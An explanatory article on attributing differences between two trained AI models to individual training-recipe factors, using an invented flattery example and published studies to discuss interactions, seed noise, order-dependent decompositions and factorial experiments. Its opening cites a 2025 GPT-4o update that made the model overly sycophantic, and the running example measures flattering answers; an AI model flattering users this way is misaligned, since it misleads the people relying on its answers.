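# Attributing differences in model behavior to individual training-recipe factors

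## Two training recipes, several differences, one gap

Attributing model behavior to training-recipe factors means working out how much each of several changes in training contributed to a difference between two AI models. The problem comes up whenever a developer changes more than one thing between versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, reports that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes that had looked beneficial individually but together made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). A few more training runs sometimes settle which change was responsible, but in other cases the question has no single answer, no matter how many runs are done.

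### What goes into a recipe

A training recipe is everything, apart from chance, that determines how a model turns out: the data, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights), the reward signals, the schedule and the compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines it in much the same way and concludes that the same procedure applied to new data is a new recipe.

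A language model's training recipe runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (word fragment) across a very large body of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recipe in full for an open model with 32 billion parameters. That model trains on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in each of two further stages, then goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

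Commercial developers publish far less. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as sources and says that post-training (everything after pretraining) followed, but gives no amounts. An outsider comparing two such models may not even be able to list the differences between their recipes.

A factor is one part of the recipe that a developer can set either as in recipe A or as in recipe B. Factors can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) treats post-training as one "bundled variable" that covers the algorithm, data, curation and output format, so its comparisons cannot separate their effects. *CoTrace* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, has a similar bundle. One way of building the training data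 led to no accepted updates of a 9-billion-parameter model, and another led to two. But the two methods differed in six respects, including the cap on examples per task and the reuse of older data, so the comparison is between whole recipes.

The behavior can be any number that an evaluator computes from the finished model, such as the percentage of flattering answers, a test score, or a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text. The choice of measure affects how large a gap there is to explain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. The models' accuracy on Greek problems hardly changed, but the share of Greek questions on which they reasoned in Greek rose from zero to about 98%.

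### Eight cells, two of them known

For a set of factors S, v(S) is the behavior of the model trained with the factors in S set as in recipe B and all the others set as in recipe A. A cell is one combination of settings together with the behavior of the model trained on it. Each factor has two settings, so k factors give 2^k cells, which is eight for three factors and 1,024 for ten.

The running example is invented. Recipes A and B differ in training data (D), reward signal (R) and length of reinforcement learning (L). The behavior is flattery, measured as the percentage of answers that are flattering.

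| Factors set as in recipe B | Flattering answers (%) |
|---|---|
| none (recipe A) | 10 |
| D | 12 |
| R | 16 |
| L | 10 |
| D, R | 30 |
| D, L | 13 |
| R, L | 17 |
| D, R, L (recipe B) | 34 |

The gap is the behavior under recipe B minus the behavior under recipe A, here 34 − 10 = 24 percentage points.

Comparing the two finished models gives only the top and bottom rows of the table above. Those two scores would be the same if each factor added 8 points regardless of the others, or if the new data accounted for the whole gap. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that try to improve machine-learning methods. It shows that the scores of the baseline and the complete new method do not determine even the sign of a single design decision's effect. Attributing the gap to individual factors therefore requires training at least one intermediate model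 that combines parts of both recipes.

That can be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs to train the first version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. If all the factors lie in post-training, the cells can share one pretrained base, and only the last nine days or so need repeating. If one of the factors is the pretraining data, pretraining has to be repeated too, and that is most of the cost. Single-factor comparisons are sometimes a by-product of model development. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1, which is close to a change in L alone.

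Some cells may not exist. Wang and colleagues give the example of a training objective that uses a particular data representation and is meaningless without it. Likewise, if recipe A had no reinforcement learning, no model could combine B's reward signal with A's length of reinforcement learning.

What makes the missing cells matter is interaction, the amount by which one factor's effect changes when another factor switches from A to B. Keep L as in recipe A. Under the old reward, the new data raise the rate from 10 to 12, an effect of 2 points. Under the new reward they raise it from 16 to 30, an effect of 14. The interaction between D and R is the difference between those effects:

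v(DR) − v(D) − v(R) + v(∅) = 30 − 12 − 16 + 10 = 12 points,

where ∅ stands for the empty set, that is, recipe A. It is easy to imagine a mechanism: the new data contain many agreeable answers, the new reward pays for agreeableness, and neither does much alone. Had the two effects simply added up, D and R together would have given 18%.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If the new data multiplied the rate by 1.2 and the new reward independently multiplied it by 1.6, the two together would give a rate of 19.2%. That would be a small interaction in percentage points and none in ratios. The 30% in the table is an interaction on both scales.

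### Three questions about one factor

Once we have all eight cells, we can still ask at least three different questions about the new data, and people often conflate them.

If the developer puts the old data back into recipe B and leaves the rest alone, the rate falls from 34 to 17, so reverting D removes 17 points. This is the relevant number for deciding how to repair recipe B, and it is specific to that recipe.

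With the short reinforcement learning, the new data add 2 points under the old reward and 14 under the new one. With the longer reinforcement learning, they add 3 and 17, respectively. The average of the four effects is 9 points. This average is more useful to a team that wants to reuse the data in a future recipe but does not yet know the other settings, provided the four combinations are about equally relevant to it.

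*What share of the gap does each factor account for?* Shares have to add up to the full gap of 24 points, but the effects of reverting each factor don't. Reverting the data removes 17 points and reverting the reward removes 34 − 13 = 21, for a total of 38. The total exceeds the gap because much of the flattery in recipe B requires both the new data and the new reward, so reverting either one removes it, and it is counted twice. Turning these numbers into shares requires a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two factors, and the table doesn't contain one.

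*Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. It separates forward questions, about what an action does, from reverse questions, about what caused an outcome. Reverting a factor and averaging its effect both answer forward questions, while "Why does B flatter so much more than A?" is a reverse question. The usual approach to a reverse question is to ask forward questions whose answers together explain the outcome. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) gives a less optimistic view of this approach, because reverse questions require reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and even that cannot fully remove their ambiguity.

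Data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behavior, has a related split. As *Position* (2026) points out, some methods estimate each example's influence as if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate its influence on the model produced by the actual run. Since later data influence a model more, the two approaches can give different answers without either being wrong.

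### Seed noise

Two runs of the same recipe produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A seed is the number that sets these choices, and seed noise is the variation between runs of the same recipe that differ only in their seed. So v(S), which we have treated as a fixed number so far, has to mean the average over runs, and any single run gives v(S) plus an error.

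Variation between training seeds can be larger than the differences a team is trying to explain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks treating their flat accuracy as a data problem and built five more training corpora to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point spread. One accuracy effect, of 6.9 points, still held up because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models. The amount of noise depends on the behavior being measured as well as on the recipe. Over the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

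The number of runs needed to compare two recipes rises quickly as the gap between them shrinks. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one recipe. If a team runs each recipe k times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the resolution of such a comparison as 2.80 standard errors, the smallest true gap that the comparison will detect four times in five at the usual 5% significance level. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), where σ is about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

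Chen and colleagues also show the risk of singling out the most impressive result. They compared training orders for six pairs of mathematical skills. The largest difference in the fraction of correct answers was 0.062, above the 0.054 that was the smallest difference three seeds could resolve. Two repetitions of that comparison gave differences of +0.010 and −0.015. The largest of several noisy differences is probably large partly by luck. The noise also varied considerably between pairs, so a σ borrowed from another recipe may be very inaccurate.

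Ordinary error bars do not help much here, since they usually reflect only the variation from the choice of test questions. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), results on one seed improved steadily as the training set grew, and the 95% interval for one of the size increases excluded zero. The improvement did not appear on three new seeds.

Measuring seed noise properly requires repeated training runs, so a substitute that takes less compute is attractive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They found that benchmarks that varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last few saved versions within a single run. Variation within a run is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but this finding doesn't justify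 using it as σ in the formula, which *What Broke & Why* explicitly rules out.

Small gaps can still be informative. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a short initial phase of training on an artificial bracket language raised average test performance by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds, while the baseline varied by only 0.5. On a separate grammar test, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

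An average can also mislead when some runs fail outright. Choi and colleagues ran one training recipe for detecting made-up answers 59 times. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five missed the required level, and several were close to guessing. The mean fell between the successful and failed runs, and almost no run scored near it. If two recipes like this have different means, the gap may come from a difference in how often training fails, and the failure rate would then be the better behavior to explain.

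A team should therefore establish that a gap exceeds the noise before splitting it among factors, since otherwise it may be dividing up random variation. Splitting a gap is also harder than detecting it. Suppose σ in the running example is 2 points in every cell. With one run of each finished model, a team can detect a gap of about 8 points, so the 24-point gap is easily detectable. The interaction between D and R combines four cells, each with its own error, so one run per cell can detect an interaction of about 11 points, and the actual interaction of 12 is barely large enough. Detecting the 4 points that disappear on reverting L would take four runs of each of the two recipes involved. Detecting the 2 points that the new data add on their own would take sixteen runs of each.

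## Changing one factor at a time, and why the order matters

Suppose a team has run enough seeds to know the result in all eight cells of the running example. One natural way to split the 24-point gap is sequential decomposition, in which the team starts from recipe A, switches the factors to their B settings one at a time, and credits each factor with the change at its step. Three factors can be switched in six orders, and here each order gives a different split.

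| Order of switching | Credit to D | Credit to R | Credit to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, R, L | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| D, L, R | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| R, D, L | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| R, L, D | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| L, D, R | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| L, R, D | 17 | 7 | 0 |

Depending on the order, the new data (D) add between 2 and 17 points, the new reward (R) between 6 and 21, and the longer reinforcement learning (L) between 0 and 4. Even with no mistakes, a team using the first order would report that the reward mattered nine times as much as the data, while a team using the fourth would report that the data mattered almost three times as much as the reward.

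Every row adds up to 24, which makes a sequential decomposition look more trustworthy than it is. The total comes out right because each intermediate cell appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the order D, R, L:

[v(D) − v(∅)] + [v(DR) − v(D)] + [v(DRL) − v(DR)] = v(DRL) − v(∅) = 24.

The factors' contributions add up to the total difference in any order and whatever the measured values are, so a correct total is no evidence that the difference has been divided correctly among the factors. With ten factors there are 3,628,800 orders, each with nine intermediate models, and most teams train the models for only one order. A factor's contribution can differ between orders, and Shapley values handle this by averaging it over all of them.

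Another common approach is to measure every factor from the same reference recipe. Adding each factor alone to recipe A gives 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 points, a third of the gap. Removing each factor alone from recipe B, as in an ablation, gives 17 + 21 + 4 = 42 points, almost twice the gap. The two totals differ because of joint effects. Pairs of factors add 14 points beyond their separate effects (12 from D and R, and 1 from each of the other two pairs), and combining all three adds another 2. The sum of the single additions leaves out all 16 of these points. The sum of the single removals includes each pair's joint effect twice and the three-way effect three times, which gives 8 + 2 × 14 + 3 × 2 = 42.

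According to *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021), one-factor-at-a-time analysis cannot detect interactions. That is true of single changes from one reference recipe, but someone explaining a gap also has the other finished model and can compare the total of 8 or 42 with the actual 24. The mismatch proves that interactions exist, but locating them requires testing more of the missing combinations, as a factorial design does.

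### When all orders agree

All orders give the same credits exactly when there are no interactions. To see why, take any order and swap two neighboring factors, i and j. Let S be the set of factors that come before them. The swap affects only the credits of i and j, because every other step still connects the same two cells. If i used to come first, its credit changes by

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S),

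and j's credit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. This expression is the interaction between i and j when the factors in S are set as in recipe B. Swapping D and R at the start of the first row, for example, raises D's credit from 2 to 14 and lowers R's from 18 to 6, while L keeps its 4 points. The 12 points that move are the interaction between D and R computed earlier.

If every such interaction is zero, swapping two neighboring factors in the order never changes the attributions. A series of these swaps can turn any order into any other, so all orders give the same attributions. If even one interaction is not zero, two orders that differ only by the corresponding swap give different attributions.

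Checking whether the single additions and the single removals each sum to the gap is a weaker check, because interactions can cancel. For example, three factors might each add 5 points alone, while the first and second together add 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the first and third together add 4 points less. The gap is then 15 points, and both the single additions (5 + 5 + 5) and the single removals (5 + 9 + 1) sum to it. But the second factor adds 5 points when it is introduced before the first and 9 when it is introduced after.

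### Points, ratios and changes of sign

Changing the scale can make an interaction disappear. Suppose the rate of a behavior is 10 percent with neither factor, 20 percent with either one alone, and 40 percent with both. In percentage points, the first factor changed adds 10 and the second adds 20, so the order matters. In ratios, each factor doubles the rate in either order. If the rate with both were 30 percent, the factors would interact in ratios but not in points. Two factors that each have some effect alone always interact on at least one of these scales.

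The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit measuring how many more users receive flattering answers, while ratios suit quantities that multiply, such as savings in compute. Odds are a third option for percentages. On that scale, the factors in the first example interact again, because two factors that each raise the rate from 10 to 20 percent would together raise it to 36 percent, not 40, if they did not interact.

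In the running example, the factors still interact when their effects are measured as ratios. The model trained with recipe B flatters 3.4 times as much as the one trained with recipe A, but the effects of adding each factor alone multiply to 1.92, and the effects of removing each factor alone multiply to about 5.9.

Changing the scale cannot help when a factor raises the behavior in one order and lowers it in another, because any scale that keeps larger values larger also keeps the direction of each step. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (Duersch, Veillon and colleagues, 2026) may provide an example. Their model of crystal structures has five optional components. Instead of training all 32 combinations, they switched the components on one by one and then off in the same sequence. Read backwards, the second half adds the components in the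 opposite order.

One component, rms-bias, raised the loss by 0.066 in the first order and lowered it by 0.053 in the second. Another, mlp-bias, lowered the loss by 0.104 and then raised it by 0.070. Each configuration was trained only once, and Duersch and colleagues say they would need more seeds to resolve these effects, so the reversals could be partly noise. The results for two other components are easier to believe because their direction was the same in both orders. Scaling each attention head's output separately raised the loss by about 0.2 in both, and a new way of assigning chemical elements to slots lowered it by 0.07 and 0.09.

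### Two earlier paths

In a well-known sequential decomposition from computer vision, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022, *A ConvNet for the 2020s*) started with ResNet-50, an older image classifier built from convolutions (small filters that slide over the image). They changed it step by step toward the design of the Swin Transformer, a newer competitor, and called the result ConvNeXt. Accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 76.1% to 82.0%, against 81.3% for the Swin Transformer. The first step modernized only the training procedure and added 2.7 of the 5.9 points. So a large part of the advantage that researchers usually credited to the Transformer's design may have come from its training procedure.

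The measured effects of some later steps depend on where they fall in the path. Moving one layer within each block lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%, and enlarging the filters then brought it back to 80.6%. Liu and colleagues describe the move as a prerequisite for the larger filters, so it would be misleading to attribute a 0.7-point loss to the move and a 0.7-point gain to the filters. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization (two ways of rescaling a network's internal signals) gained 0.1 points near the end of the path, although the same replacement hurts performance in the original ResNet. Effects can also depend on model size. Widening the middle of each block gained 0.1 points in this model and 0.7 in a larger one.

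Liu and colleagues chose their order by hand. *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) describes a way to set the order from measured performance. The paper examines which changes mattered when automatic tuning made a solver for hard search problems much faster. Its procedure starts from one configuration, tries each remaining change separately, keeps the one with the best result, and repeats until it reaches the other configuration. For the solver SPEAR, where tuning had changed 21 parameters, this takes at most 231 trial configurations, while testing every combination of changes would take about two million. The first change alone accounted for 99.92% of the improvement on test problems.

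Fawcett and Hoos knew that a greedy procedure can miss better paths, so they also ran it in reverse and got similar results. With one parameter so dominant, the order of the others hardly matters. In general, however, agreement between the two directions does not rule out interactions. In the running example, always choosing the largest increase from A gives the order R, D, L, and always choosing the smallest loss from B retraces the same path. The data is credited with 14 points in both directions, even though other orders give it as little as 2 or as much as 17.

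### Taking a modern Transformer apart

The most direct test of these ideas on language models is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They tried to explain a published estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance.

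For the ablations, they trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried several learning rates for each version, and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
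|---|---|---|
| normalization before each block | normalization after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| rotary position encoding | sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| cosine learning-rate schedule | older schedules | under 1.05× |

Then they built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule but kept AdamW. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent architecture that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the gains predicted an advantage of 21.7 times, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times.

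The second comparison adds less evidence than it seems to. Going from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the prediction (21.7/3.55) and the measurement (7.9/1.33), so nearly all of the discrepancy between them comes from the same four changes as before.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components help each other, even though the paper calls their improvements "sub-multiplicative". Each gain in the table is the loss from removing one component from the modern Transformer, like the 17, 21 and 4 points in the running example. When these losses combined exceed the loss from removing everything, the components tend to work better together, and the separate removals count their joint benefit more than once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary on the paper, describes these numbers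 as the gains that "the additions make separately", but nobody added the components separately to the Retro Transformer. If they had, the product of the gains might well have been smaller than the joint gain instead of larger. With only two components, this would be certain, because on a logarithmic scale the joint gain is exactly halfway between the sum of the single additions and the sum of the single removals.

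Gundlach and colleagues explain the excess with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine put into a modern car may perform worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. This claim is stronger than saying that the components help each other, because it requires a hybrid to perform worse than the fully old design. That never happens in the running example, where removing any one factor lowers performance by less than the whole gap.

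Two of the measured hybrids do fit the analogy. The modern Transformer needs 1.87 times as much compute with normalization after each block, and 1.44 times as much with the old position encoding. With all four components reverted, it needs only 1.33 times as much. Reverting the other three components in the hybrid with the old normalization would therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4.

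A footnote in the paper undermines this result. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across models of several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual training curves instead, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro version and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. No single reversion then loses more efficiency than reverting everything, so the engine analogy no longer fits. The product of the separate losses still exceeds the joint loss, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. The 2.7-fold joint gain is arguably the fairer comparison, because the single ablations used only one model size and so cannot be estimated from a fit across sizes. The case for some interaction among these components is therefore reasonable, but its strength depends heavily on the estimation method.

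### Gains that grow with compute

Since compute is part of the recipe, a gain that changes with the amount of compute is an interaction like any other, and it turned out to be the most important one in this study. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. For each architecture they fitted a curve to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they found:

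- modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

When the two losses are set equal, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain, which rises from 7.9× at the smallest scale to 29× and then to an extrapolated 77× or so. Forethought gives the corresponding figures from an earlier version of the paper as 6×, 28× and 91×, at about 10^15 FLOPs, 10^17 FLOPs and the original 2017 Transformer's training compute. The Retro Transformer's exponent, 0.089, is close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the gain from the four smaller changes stays almost constant as compute increases.

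How much better a Transformer is than an LSTM therefore depends on the compute, and so does the Transformer's share of progress since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and get a total gain of about 3,360 times. Replacing the LSTM contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. They attribute 72% of the total to replacing the LSTM. This is a share of the logarithm of the gain, because factors that multiply have percentage shares only on a scale where they add.

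The extrapolation extends to more than ten thousand times the compute used in the experiments, so small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the total. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent. The first range is more informative because it is consistent with the losses they observed, but it still spans a factor of more than 70. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they reported a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The finding that the gain grows with compute within the measured range is much better supported than any of these totals.

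The reference recipe also affects how fast progress appears to be. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers trained with more compute every year but no new algorithms. These models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as scale increases. Their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, does not grow, because the gain is a factor of 2 at every scale.

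The 0% figure assumes that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2 times, which Forethought disputes. Gundlach and colleagues took that factor from the literature and did not test these models themselves. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs and the other 20 times at 10^20. If those studies are right, the second growth rate is above zero, but their estimates are too far apart to show by how much. There is still no reason to expect it to match the rate measured against LSTMs.

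### Whether to retune after each change

Changing one factor often changes which hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate) work best. A team that trains an intermediate model therefore has to decide whether to keep the old settings or tune them again, and the two choices measure different effects.

Let f(o, h) be the performance of a model trained with optimizer o and hyperparameters h. With fixed hyperparameters, the effect of a new optimizer is

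f(new, h) − f(old, h).

With retuning, it is

max f(new, h) − max f(old, h),

where each maximum is over all the settings that the team considers. The two effects can even have opposite signs, if the new optimizer is better at its best but worse at the old settings.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for training language models, with ten alternatives and tuned each one separately. The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times for models with up to about half a billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the optimizers they tested were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

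Much of the claimed advantage had come from poor settings for AdamW. Many papers had copied their baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues also found that small departures from the best settings could reverse the ranking of two optimizers.

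Separate tuning also has limits. Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no single change did. This search can miss two changes that help only in combination, just as adding D and R separately to recipe A misses most of their effect.

Retuning is clearly right when choosing an optimizer for a new model, but less clearly right when explaining the gap between two existing models. Recipe B's learning rate is part of recipe B, and a retuned intermediate model may use a learning rate that belongs to neither recipe. If the team also retunes the two end recipes, the credits will add up to the gap between two retuned models instead of the gap it wanted to explain. But if it never retunes, an intermediate model may do badly just because its learning rate was chosen for a different optimizer. A practical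 compromise is to treat the optimizer and its settings as a single factor. The credits then add up to the actual gap, but they don't separate the optimizer's effect from that of its settings.

Teams usually choose hyperparameters to lower the loss or raise test scores, not to reach a particular rate of a behavior such as flattery. Retuning an intermediate model for test scores might also change how often it flatters, and a sequential decomposition would attribute that change to whichever factor the team had just switched.

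The same issue affects the earlier examples. Liu and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters along the path to ConvNeXt, in a training procedure close to those developed for Transformers. Some steps may have improved accuracy partly because they made the network better suited to that procedure. They also had to turn off the averaging of model weights over training because it badly hurt the versions with batch normalization. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD performed very poorly with batches of more than 128 examples. With batches of 64 and settings recommended for SGD, AdamW's advantage was only 1.67 times. They warn that better hyperparameters could shrink other gaps too, including the one between Transformers and LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs.

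### Components that need other components

Some factors cannot be changed on their own. When Liu and colleagues gave ConvNeXt separate layers for reducing image resolution, training diverged (became unstable and failed). After they added normalization layers where the resolution changes, the same change helped raise accuracy from 81.5% to 82.0%. Because training failed without the added normalization, the effect of the separate layers alone cannot be measured, and the gain of 0.5 percentage points can only be attributed to both changes together.

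Prerequisites also rule out some orders, which biases the credits. Suppose that, in the running example, the new reward worked only with the new data. The cells with R but not D would not exist, leaving only the three orders in which D comes before R. In these, the data are credited with 2 or 3 points and the reward with 18 to 21. The credits vary little between orders, but only because the data always come before the reward, so the reward is always credited with the joint effect. Removing the new data from recipe B would instead make the data appear responsible for the whole gap, because the new reward would have to come out too, lowering the rate from 34 to 10.

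The greedy paths of Fawcett and Hoos have a similar bias. Some solver parameters do nothing until another parameter, their parent, has a particular value. The procedure skips such a parameter until it has switched the parent. If the parent has little effect, the procedure can switch it very late, even when the dependent parameter is important.

Wang and colleagues built their automated research system, DAGLoop, to plan ablations around prerequisites. In their example, an objective needs a particular data representation, so the system compares a model that has both with one that has only the representation. It also checks whether the representation has the property that the objective needs, and does not reject it for failing to raise the score on its own. When several changes produce an effect only together, DAGLoop tests them together and credits the effect to the group rather than dividing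 it among the changes.

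## Factorial experiments: training the missing combinations

In a factorial design, a team trains a model for every combination of factor settings, or for a balanced selection of them, instead of following a single path from one recipe to the other. The team can then measure each factor's effect under different settings of the others and locate interactions that single changes can only suggest. This takes more runs than a sequential decomposition, but fewer than one might expect, because every run helps to estimate every effect.

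### Main effects and interaction contrasts

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged equally over all settings of the other factors. For the new data (D), this is the 9-point average from earlier. The new reward adds 6, 18, 7 or 21 points depending on the other two factors, an average of 13, and the longer reinforcement learning adds 0, 1, 1 or 4, an average of 1.5. The main effect also equals the difference between the average for models with the factor's new setting and the average for those with the old one. For example, the four models with the new data flatter in 22.25% of answers on average and the four with the old data in 13.25%, a difference of 9 points.

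A contrast is any such difference between the averages of two equal-sized groups of cells, and interactions have contrasts too. For D and R, one group contains the cells where the two factors match (both old or both new), and the other contains the cells where they differ. The averages are 21 and 14.5, so the D–R contrast is 6.5 points. That is half the interaction as defined earlier. The new data add 2.5 points on average under the old reward and 15.5 under the new one, a difference of 13. Statisticians usually halve this difference so that all contrasts have the same form.

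| Contrast | Points |
|---|---|
| D | 9.0 |
| R | 13.0 |
| L | 1.5 |
| D–R | 6.5 |
| D–L | 1.0 |
| R–L | 1.0 |
| D–R–L | 0.5 |

The three main effects add up to 23.5 points, and the three-way contrast accounts for the remaining half point of the 24-point gap. The pairwise contrasts do not contribute because recipes A and B are both "matching" cells for every pair of factors, so a pairwise interaction shifts both recipes by the same amount. With two factors, the main effects always add up to the gap exactly.

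### Crossing an algorithm with its implementation details

A well-known early example comes from reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) replaced an older algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Both limit how much the agent's behavior can change in one update, and researchers generally credited PPO's better results to its method of doing this, clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the comparison versions of TRPO lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained the two missing combinations, PPO without the details and TRPO with them. Each reward below is an average over at least 80 agents.

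| Task | TRPO | PPO without details | TRPO with details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO outscores TRPO by 501 points, and the main effects are 408 points for the details and 93 for the algorithm. The corresponding effects are 397 and 73 on Hopper, and 288 and −68 on Humanoid. The details therefore explain most of PPO's advantage on all three tasks, which was the paper's main conclusion.

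The Humanoid results don't fit the paper's further claim that the choice of algorithm makes no significant difference once the details are fixed. PPO scores 88 points higher than TRPO without the details and 224 points lower with them, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. Engstrom and colleagues' summary measures don't show this reversal because they take the larger of the two differences and ignore its sign.

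The two "with details" versions also differ somewhat. The PPO settings came from an existing codebase, but for TRPO the team searched for the best combination and added its own schedule, so part of the 1,030 may reflect better tuning.

The team also removed clipping from PPO and searched again for the best details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result indistinguishable from full PPO. That is true on Humanoid (831 without clipping, 806 with it) but not on Walker2d (2,867 against 3,292), where again the intervals don't overlap.

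Treating nine details as one factor doesn't show which of them matter. Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to train all 16 combinations of four of the details, with five seeds each, and found that three of the four mattered: reward scaling, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. Testing all nine details this way would have required 512 combinations.

### One run, several comparisons

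Suppose again that the seed noise σ is 2 points. If a team trains each of the eight cells in the running example once, every main effect is the difference between two averages of four runs. Its standard error is

σ√(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.4 points.

The team would need 16 runs to get the same precision by changing one factor at a time from recipe A, with four runs of recipe A and four of each single change. The factorial design needs half as many because it uses all eight runs to estimate each factor's effect. In general, every contrast in a balanced two-level design with N runs has a standard error of 2σ/√N.

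Medical researchers also use factorial designs to test several changes on the same participants. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial of six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive on their performance. Each of the 638 participants saw one of 32 combinations, so only about 20 people saw any given combination. But roughly half of all participants saw each change, so the researchers could compare them with the other half.

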